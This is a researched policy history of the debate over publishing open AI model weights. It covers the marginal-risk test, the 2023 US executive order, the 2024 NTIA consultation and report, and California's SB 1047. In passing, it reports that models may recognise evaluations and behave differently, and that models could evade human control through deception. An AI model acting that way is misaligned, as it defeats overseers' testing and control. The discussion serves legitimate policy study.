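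The complete study, by David Thiel and colleagues, was about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They first measured the existing level and found that photorealistic generated images were less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They showed that most of the generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They described new harms, such as the extra work for police who must separate generated images from pictures of real children in danger, as well as the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

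The scores explain much of the disagreement over the evidence, because one researcher could have examined what a model can do while another examined what existing defences would stop. The scores do not show that open models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, only insufficient by itself to prove added risk. They also chose and scored the seven studies themselves, and a different seven might have scored better.

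The cyberattack rating applied to the paper by Seger and colleagues, which was about future models. Nobody could have supplied the evidence in the fourth column for models that did not yet exist. The test can include forecasts among its assumptions, but a forecast will always score worse than a count of past harms, so the test is least informative about the models that most worried safety advocates.

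Kapoor and colleagues listed other limits of the marginal-risk test. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether to publish a model. It also covers only known dangers. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control, which they called speculative, so half of the advocates' case is outside the test's scope. Mozilla (2024) disputed that "unknown unknown" security risks were a good reason to limit access. With other groups, it urged the US government to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of models.

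The test nevertheless became the shared framework for the dispute. The NTIA adopted it in its 2024 report, and companies that publish weights use it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommended that developers compare each model with existing tools and closed models before release. They wrote that most evaluations still fail to do this systematically.

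### Small steps and a rising total

The main objection from the safety side is that the test misses risk that builds up across releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Bengio, warned that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

Suppose that a type of attack succeeds 1% of the time, and that each new open model raises the success rate by a fifth. The first release raises it to 1.2%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points that few people would think worth a ban. The second raises it to 1.44%. Each developer compares its model with the last one and truthfully reports a modest increase. After ten releases, the rate is about 6.2%. A rule against releases that raise the risk by more than a quarter would have allowed all ten, even though attacks now succeed about six times as often as at the start.

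Comparing open models with closed ones has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues recommended the heaviest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. But as closed models improve, open models can become much more capable, and so more useful to attackers, while still qualifying for the lighter measures.

Kapoor and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Their fourth step lets an assessor choose a baseline other than the latest model, even a hypothetical one, such as a world in which the developer had offered the model only through an API. In the invented example, an assessor who compared the tenth model with the world before the first would see the whole increase. But Kapoor and colleagues do not specify which baseline to use, and a developer who wants to publish has a strong incentive to choose the most recent one.

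They also answer that defences change, which is why the fifth step exists. If defenders cut the success rate by a sixth between releases, they cancel the increase and the rate stays at 1%. If they cut it by only a tenth, it passes 2% after ten releases. So whether the total climbs depends on how fast defences improve relative to models, which will differ from one danger to another. A company can patch its software in days, while a country may take years to improve how it detects and contains epidemics. Open models can speed up some of this work, since defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems.

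Defenders of openness can also point out that a single developer has little influence over the total risk. If other models already allow nearly the same harm, withholding one more gives up its benefits for almost no gain in safety. That reasoning is correct for a single release but fails as a general policy, because every developer can use it to justify a small increase in risk, and those increases add up.

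The sensible remedy is to keep the test and add a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues did roughly this, keeping the marginal comparison but proposing to suspend release whenever a model crosses "red lines", levels of dangerous ability that do not move when competitors advance. They also wanted developers to review periodically whether accumulated gains in ability had changed what was safe to publish. They judged a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. A fixed limit brings back the problem the marginal test was meant to avoid, since a developer may have to withhold a model whose abilities people can already get elsewhere.

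### Who has to prove what

People who agreed on the marginal-risk test could still disagree about what to do when evidence was thin, as it usually was in 2024. The Stanford HAI submission put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. Anyone who claimed that open models posed unusual risks had to show how these models differed from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models, and substantial duties for developers should rest on "substantial empirical evidence". The submission made an exception for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, for which it said the evidence already existed. Even there, it suggested that it might be best to intervene downstream of the model, for example on the websites where people share the images.

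The AI Frontiers commentary took the same position more sharply a year later, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It compared AI with speech, groceries and electricity, which it said nobody would restrict without specific evidence of harm. The electricity comparison also supports the other side, because governments require electrical goods to meet safety standards before a particular product has shocked anyone.

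Safety advocates would put the burden of proof on the developer. Anderljung and colleagues wanted proof that a dangerous capability could be deployed safely before anyone published it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) called for safety assurances before powerful open releases, and warned that the absence of a catastrophe so far was no evidence of safety. That warning is too strong, because years of wide use without a disaster are some evidence that the models in use are safe, though they are little evidence about a much more capable, unreleased model.

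The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. With open weights, waiting too long is the harder mistake to correct, because a government can repeal a bad rule but cannot recall released weights. A bad rule also does permanent harm, though this is harder to see because nobody can count the products that were never built or the flaws that outsiders never found.

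Both standards are also impossible to meet in full. A model cannot have a record of real harm before its release, so that evidence will always arrive too late. Developers also cannot prove a model safe, since no set of tests can cover everything people might do with the weights. They can, however, test before release whether a model gives real help with a dangerous task, including after someone has removed its safeguards, and compare the result with what people can do without it.

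The two sides are closer on such testing than on anything else. The AI Frontiers commentary accepted that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations of frontier models before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish. By August 2026, as Semafor reported, Amodei thought that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, not only open ones. The two sides still disagree about what should happen when test results are ambiguous, since the defenders would let the developer publish the model and the advocates would make it wait.

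## The 2023 US executive order and the 2024 NTIA consultation

Both sides took their arguments to the US government, which decided to study open weights before regulating them. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. He required developers of the largest models to report to the government but did not restrict the publication of weights. He also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and recommend a policy.

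### What the order covered

The order's rules for powerful models applied to dual-use foundation models. A model had to meet five conditions to count as one:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally learned by self-supervision, meaning from raw data that nobody had labelled.
- It had at least tens of billions of weights.
- People could use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

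The definition's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards against these uses, such as training it to refuse harmful requests.

The size condition left gaps, which NTIA acknowledged when it applied the definition with a floor of 10 billion weights. Evo, a published model that designs DNA and proteins, has 7 billion, and the largest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion had about 3 billion. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order, was also below the floor with about 8 billion weights, but on several standard tests it beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which was above it.

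Companies developing dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set more precise conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty was the same for open and closed models, and a company that had reported could still publish its weights.

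The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, thought the compute threshold would soon be outdated. MIRI (2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. On that estimate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would need about an eighth as many two years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. MIRI considered the threshold adequate for deciding which companies should share safety information. For the longer term, it wanted a regulator that could quickly lower the threshold based on forecasts, and it wanted research into measuring dangerous abilities directly. Lowering the threshold would keep dangerous models covered, but it would also bring in more developers, including smaller ones.

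Section 4.6 of the order described publishing model weights as a source of both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society, and to report to the president on risks, benefits and possible rules. The department was to act through NTIA and consult the State Department.

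### Who influenced the text

Some of the advocates' influence on the order is documented. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities frontier models might acquire, and suggested 10^26 operations as a first guide to which models to regulate. The order uses the same number and almost the same phrase. Its drafters probably knew the paper or worked with people who did. The match does not show who proposed the wording, and company staff as well as safety researchers wrote the paper.

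In December 2023, Politico reported that staff of RAND, a research institute, had helped draft the order, including its reporting rules. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

In an earlier NTIA consultation, in June 2023, Anthropic (2023) had also urged the agency to require outside adversarial testing before the release of an advanced system. The executive order only required companies to report the results of the tests they ran.

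All of this concerns the definition and the reporting duty. Section 4.6 may have been a compromise between officials who wanted limits on weights and officials who did not, or companies such as Meta may have prevented something stronger. Both explanations are reasonable but conjectural.

The consultation shows influence from both sides more clearly. NTIA's notice setting out the questions, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, has a footnote citing the paper by Seger and colleagues, the fullest case for withholding weights, to support a sentence on how open models could spread the benefits of AI. For the idea that openness is a matter of degree, NTIA cited the Stanford researchers who had proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on “Risks and Benefits” of Open-Weight AI Models* (2024) reported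 that NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told a panel before the comment deadline that the agency had already learned how important it was to focus on marginal risks and benefits. NTIA had thus adopted the measure of danger favored by defenders of open release before it had weighed any evidence.

### The consultation

NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March (NTIA 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that this period was too short. NTIA counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave the number as 362.

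NTIA asked for definitions, evidence and policy ideas. For example, it asked whether a model counts as widely available once 10,000 organisations have it, or only once a million do. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, which tests could reveal the risks of publication, whether anyone could regain control of published weights, and how far the risks exceeded those of closed models and ordinary software. It invited comments on models outside the order's definition too, which mattered because many of the models that caused concern fell outside it.

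### What safety-minded commenters asked for

MIRI made the most demanding proposal. It wanted the government to set a precedent that developers may publish weights only when they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. It thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it considered their openness valuable to outside researchers. For more capable models, it suggested that the government promote structured access to their inner workings.

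MIRI also described what would justify confidence in a model's safety. To test for misuse, evaluators would use every feasible enhancement to try to get the model to help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had drawn out the model's full abilities, the model might be safe to publish. Harm that a model causes on its own is harder to test for, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. MIRI pointed to early signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It added that nobody could yet establish the true limits of a model's abilities.

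These positions leave a very capable model with no way to qualify for open release. MIRI excused existing models because it judged them, in general, too weak, but under its own standard such a judgement would not be enough for their successors. Like the condition Anderljung and colleagues had proposed, the rule would in practice have been a ban until someone invented better tests.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, recommended in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

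The narrowest proposal came from biosecurity specialists, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. They asked the government to concentrate on the danger that a model might make it much easier to bring back pandemic viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and the danger that it might make it much easier to create new ones. They accepted that studies so far had not found that models gave people planning an attack a statistically significant advantage over a search engine, but they thought current models were a poor guide to later ones.

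Their best example was Evo, whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data as a precaution. Less than a month after they published the model, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. That work was not itself dangerous, since scientists commonly use these viruses to carry genes in medical treatments. But it showed that developers who publish a model's weights cannot prevent others from training it on the kinds of data they left out.

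The Johns Hopkins specialists had in mind export controls, which the Commerce Department already administers. These rules can also cover information shared inside the United States, and in a few controversial cases the government has used them to stop people from publishing software. The department could conceivably use them to forbid a developer to put dangerous weights online. The specialists wanted it to work out which abilities would justify this, and whether similar models would still be available from countries beyond American control. They did not want controls imposed yet. They noted that the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on technology for biological and chemical weapons, exempts software in the public domain. Unless that exemption changed, other members would have little basis for adopting the same controls.

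Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that the US restricted sales of advanced chips partly to stop Chinese companies from training powerful models. Publishing the weights of such a model gives those companies a powerful model without the chips needed to train it. Leading Chinese laboratories had also copied the design and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

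He saw one advantage for the US, since rivals who rely on American models may neglect their own research. He suggested that while the US kept its lead, it could encourage the release of models level with China's best or slightly ahead, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. The policy would lose its purpose if Chinese companies published better models than the US was willing to release.

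OpenAI (2024) argued that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, open or closed, should assess them for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release. It wanted to exempt cheaper models because it considered them much less likely to be dangerous and because testing could consume a large share of a small budget. If a developer planned to publish the weights, OpenAI said, testers should also try the modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

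OpenAI also said that closed access had allowed it and Microsoft to detect and disrupt hackers working for foreign states who were misusing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. The example is fair, though OpenAI profits from selling that kind of access.

If a model proved truly dangerous, OpenAI proposed preparing society before the weights spread. A developer could warn the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, let them use the model first to find their own weaknesses, and publish the weights later. Unlike the earlier comparison with software flaws, this proposal limited the secrecy to the time the defenders needed to get ready. The company did not say who would decide when they were ready. It thought there was not yet enough evidence to rule out catastrophic risks or to call them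 imminent.

Other organisations concerned with safety asked for definitions and procedures. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, about its definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST had joined the conditions with "and". The institute wanted "or", as in the order, so that the definition would cover all the models of concern. The Future Society, a governance non-profit, asked for official risk categories, with thresholds and required precautions tied to test results. It also worried that strict rules would concentrate the market, which could make safety research and oversight harder. The Partnership on AI wanted precautions proportionate to risk, with voluntary frameworks as part of the solution.

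### What the opponents replied

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, told NTIA to learn from earlier fights over encryption. In the 1990s the US used export rules to keep strong encryption software from foreigners, but the software spread anyway. The think tank expected restrictions on open models to fail in the same way, while slowing innovation and weakening American companies. The Johns Hopkins specialists also called this history a cautionary tale, which is partly why they wanted such narrow controls. The precedent is strong evidence that small pieces of software cross borders easily, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which few organisations can build. Encryption also mainly protects people, whereas the concern here was about models that help to kill people.

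The software company Databricks wanted regulators to focus on consumer products and high-risk uses, and to place the duties on whoever deploys a model. According to the Open Source Initiative, Databricks thought open weights should be allowed even at the frontier. Rules for deployers suit a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, but they do little about criminals, who will ignore them and who were the advocates' main concern.

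The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned NTIA against generalised claims that open models are riskier, especially when they came from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. This suspicion was reasonable, though a16z itself invests in AI companies. Among the comments described above, the suspicion could apply only to OpenAI's, and OpenAI had proposed the same tests for its own models.

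The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, compared large open-weight models not only with closed models and the internet, as was usual, but also with smaller models that carry similar risks and are much harder to keep from spreading. Restricting a large model achieves little if a small one can do the same damage.

| Who | What they asked for | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
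| MIRI | Publish only with confidence that no significant harm will follow | Future powerful models |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights from becoming widely available | High-risk models |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare narrow export controls, but do not impose them yet | Models that could help cause a pandemic |
| Withers | Discourage release, but encourage it for models near China's level | The most advanced US models |
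| OpenAI | Assess and reduce catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed | Models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| Future of Life Institute (to NIST) | Use the wider definition | All dual-use models of concern |
| Center for Data Innovation | No restrictions, and a defence of open models abroad | All open models |
| Databricks | Regulate deployment and allow open weights | All, including frontier models |

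No commenter on the safety side asked the government to withdraw a model that was already public. MIRI and the Johns Hopkins specialists both judged existing language models not yet dangerous enough, and OpenAI reported that none of its own models rated as especially risky. The safety commenters asked for rules that would apply once models became dangerous, while their opponents doubted that the government should write such rules in advance.

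### The options NTIA considered

On 30 July 2024, NTIA published its report, which adopted a stricter version of the marginal-risk test. NTIA counted a risk only if open models posed more of it than closed models, smaller models, other technology, and weights already in circulation. The last condition makes sense because no rule can recall those weights, but it also means that every release raises the baseline for judging later ones, which is the weakness safety advocates saw in the test. NTIA partly guarded against this by adding that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

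The report gives little space to the loss of human control over AI, which NTIA discussed in an endnote and called "as-yet speculative". NTIA noted that people can run open models with more permissions than the developer intended. But the AI agents of the time could not carry out complex, open-ended tasks independently, so the agency decided it could not yet discuss the risk in depth. It therefore based its conclusions almost entirely on misuse and social harms.

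The agency then compared three policies.

The government could restrict weights by banning publication, controlling exports, licensing the companies that receive them, or requiring staged release or prior approval. NTIA saw two main benefits of restrictions. They would make it harder for malicious users to adapt powerful models, particularly ones trained on biological data, and for rival countries to build on American work. But they would also make advanced AI harder to examine and slow research, including research into safety and bias. They might push investment and talent into countries with looser rules. Other countries could publish equally capable models, and the danger would then remain despite US restrictions. A rule for large models would not cover the small image generators that Hugging Face had warned about.

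The government could instead monitor the technology and prepare to act. This would give it time to hire experts and allow measures aimed at specific risks, while the public kept the benefits of open models. But monitoring would be expensive, would burden small companies and might expose trade secrets. If the government did it badly, the money would do little to improve safety.

The third option was to leave open models alone or promote them, for example through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least and help researchers and small businesses most, but it would leave the government less able to detect dangers early.

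Some commenters also opposed restrictions on constitutional grounds, arguing that the First Amendment would cover the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software in disputes over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a less obvious case because nobody writes them by hand and, as Withers observed, people cannot read them. A court might still protect their publication, since researchers publish and study weights in their scientific work. NTIA left the issue open and said that any restriction would first need legal and constitutional analysis.

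NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models. It found that the evidence was insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It also argued that a ban would limit the evidence needed to settle the question, because fewer people could study the models.

Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that supports openness, welcomed the report as an "important policy landmark" and said that NTIA had rightly found many of the justifications for restrictions to be unsupported by concrete evidence. NTIA did find this, but it also found the evidence insufficient to settle the question either way, and it explicitly left open the option of restricting future models.

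### The plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and act

Under NTIA's plan, the government would begin by collecting evidence. It would encourage audits of powerful models, and require them where it had the authority. It would also fund research and decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. For each danger, it would keep a record of warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.

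Officials would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in leading closed models and in open ones. A restriction works best during that interval.

The government could restrict access to certain models if a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction, and often preferred other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials, better email filters and stronger defences in the systems that attackers might target.

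An appendix shows how officials might decide what to do about the risk that AI helps a lone person build a weapon. They would ask how much training a person needs to build the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. This table gives the responses NTIA suggested for each combination. "Models" means restricting open weights, and access to closed models, for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with dangerous data.

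| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
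| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

If a chemist with a master's degree could build the weapon with a chatbot's help, using materials from a specialist supplier who faces no legal limits, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations and the only option in two of them, where the materials are already heavily controlled.

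NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the process, not to propose actual thresholds. The grid shows that the agency could imagine restricting weights in some circumstances. It doesn't specify how sure officials must be that a model belongs in a particular cell, which the two sides disagreed about most because tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results.

NTIA also admitted a weakness in the plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their findings provide little information about the next one. Unless research and monitoring improved, the agency wrote, evidence that justified a restriction "might arise only after" models with the dangerous abilities had been developed or released. Restricting an open model after its release would be too late.

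NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. The most capable closed models tend to gain an ability months or years before open ones do, so the government could test them to learn what open models might soon be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted audits of closed models, even though its report was about open ones. The idea is sound, but it depends on the government getting access to closed models, recognising a danger in them, and making a rule before open models catch up. Commenters' estimates of the time available ranged from six months to about two years. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively.

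### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration had less than six months left to build that capacity. In its last week, it used export controls on weights, the tool that the Johns Hopkins specialists had suggested preparing. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, so a developer could release the same kind of model to the whole world without a licence.

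President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which removed the legal basis for the duty to report on large models. NTIA's report had never had legal force, and the administration that requested it had left office. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind the export rule.

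The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favoured promoting open weights, an option NTIA had considered and declined a year earlier. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer and directed the government to create a supportive environment for open models. Its two main reasons were that start-ups and researchers can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that American models might become standards around the world. Meta had made a similar argument in the consultation, telling NTIA that the broad availability of American open models served the national interest. Withers had worried that this availability would help China.

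Parts of NTIA's approach survived. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Action Plan directed it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, similar to the controls on materials in NTIA's grid. However, the plan set no thresholds at which the government would consider restricting weights, so officials who found evidence of danger would have no agreed procedure for responding. The plan also gave NTIA the new task of bringing companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

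## Laws and company policies that set a threshold for release

A third position allows developers to publish a model's weights unless the model crosses a defined threshold, in which case they must meet stricter conditions or withhold the weights. The Trump administration's Action Plan set no such threshold. California's legislature tried to set one in 2024, and the European Union, several American states and some AI companies have adopted their own. These rules use different measures of danger, and few of them can stop a release.

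### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A developer can calculate the total in advance, so a law can impose duties before training starts, and officials can check the figure against cloud bills. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Another 16 days would take the model past 10^26, the threshold in Biden's executive order and in California's bill.

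The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) expected the state's threshold of 10^26 operations to err in both directions. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many. The committee thought a model of that size was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that better data and designs might one day make one dangerous. It also thought that in five years a model trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, and that testing it rigorously would waste effort.

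To set a capability threshold, a regulator or company chooses a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon, and states how much help from a model would be too much. Testers then measure uplift, which is how much better people do the task with the model. Before an open release, as OpenAI told NTIA, testers also need to try modifying the model in the ways an attacker could.

A capability threshold measures the danger directly, and it can cover a small specialised model that falls below any compute threshold. But nobody can apply it until there is a model to test. The result also depends on the testers, because a model that fails at a task for them may succeed for someone more skilled or persistent. Phrases such as "significant uplift" are vague, and a company that tests its own product has an incentive to interpret them in its own favour.

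Thresholds work best when compute determines which models need testing and capability determines what developers may do with them, as in California's bill.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety organisation, sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. The California Chamber of Commerce, technology trade associations and much of the open-source AI community opposed it.

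The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and also models as capable as that much training would have produced in 2024. As training methods improved, this wording would have covered cheaper models and smaller developers. In June Wiener removed the clause on equivalent ability and added a condition that the computing cost more than $100 million. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, argued that the law would now weaken over time. If computing became 30% cheaper each year (an invented rate), training that cost $100 million at first would cost about $34 million three years later, and a developer could use nearly three times as many operations before the law applied. A reader replied that the most expensive models would probably show dangerous abilities first, and the bill still covered those. That is a good defence for the first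 few years, but it fails once a developer can build an equally dangerous model for less than $100 million.

The bill's shutdown duty caused the most alarm among open-model developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, objected that developers could not do this once other people had downloaded the weights. Wiener narrowed the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, and the committee assured the open-source community that its downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch". *SB 1047 Is Weakened* pointed out that this exception defeated the purpose of the rule, since downloaded models are the ones nobody can shut down. A duty that covered every copy would have banned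 open weights above the threshold, but the amended duty offered no protection once the weights were public.

Lawmakers had to decide when responsibility for a modified model passes from the original developer to the person who changed it. The June amendments made the modifier responsible after fine-tuning that used more than 25% of the original training computation. A later version replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee safety below that threshold. Leaked figures, which may be unreliable, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a person could alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much text as it was trained on, and the original developer would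 remain responsible for the result.

In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to this kind of responsibility. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also complained that the bill's standard of "reasonable assurance" was too vague, and that startups and universities would soon reach the compute threshold. A week later Wiener made further changes, which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The changes replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as a developer, and agencies could not lower that figure. Financial penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an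 imminent threat to public safety. Developers would be responsible only for harms that their models caused or materially enabled.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the final bill, shows what a developer of open weights would have had to do:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, and publish a safety plan with any sensitive parts removed.
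2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.
3. Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, including against harm from modified copies.
4. Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
5. After release, submit to annual audits from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

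Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

In practice, the fourth duty set the threshold for release. The safety plan had to cover the risks of changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards, so a developer had to consider what the model could do without its refusals. If it could help someone make a weapon capable of killing large numbers of people, the developer could probably still sell access through a well-guarded API but could not publish the weights. The rule did not mention open weights, but it would have restricted them much more than API access.

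It also contained a form of the marginal-risk test. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information elsewhere, but other covered models and copies of them did not qualify as sources. This exception partly solved the problem of the rising baseline, because a company could not justify releasing a powerful model by pointing to another company's earlier release. Models below the compute threshold still qualified as sources, so they could raise the baseline.

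Read literally, the bill's final definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although criminals would probably spend far less. The original developer could still have been responsible for a cheaper version, because the bill also covered harms that the developer's own model materially enabled, but a court would have had to settle this.

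Some critics thought these amendments did not fix the main problem. *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, accepted that the bill banned no existing model but called it a gradual phasing-out of open-source AI near the frontier. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". The coalition's forecast was reasonable if future models turned out to be dangerous without their safeguards. Otherwise, a developer who had tested them with reasonable care could have published them.

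The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open weights. Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

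His point about small models is correct, but it is a reason to add rules for them, not to drop the rules for large ones. He also presented cost and computation as an alternative to judging a system's risks, but the bill used computation to select models and then required developers to assess the risks of each. His point about high-risk settings fits an AI system that screens job applicants better than it fits open-weight models, whose developers don't know where people will use them.

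### A stricter alternative

In April 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, the Center for AI Policy offered Congress a complete draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group hoped that congressional offices would use all or part of it, according to its *Model Legislation* (2024). The draft would have created a federal agency with the power to refuse permission, whereas under SB 1047 developers would have made the first judgement about their own models' risk.

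The draft had four tiers. The agency would initially treat a general model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations as low-concern and impose no restrictions. Above that figure, a developer would have to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if the model scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. A model would be high-concern if it had an ability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. The agency would write requirements for the top tier later. Existing systems would be exempt.

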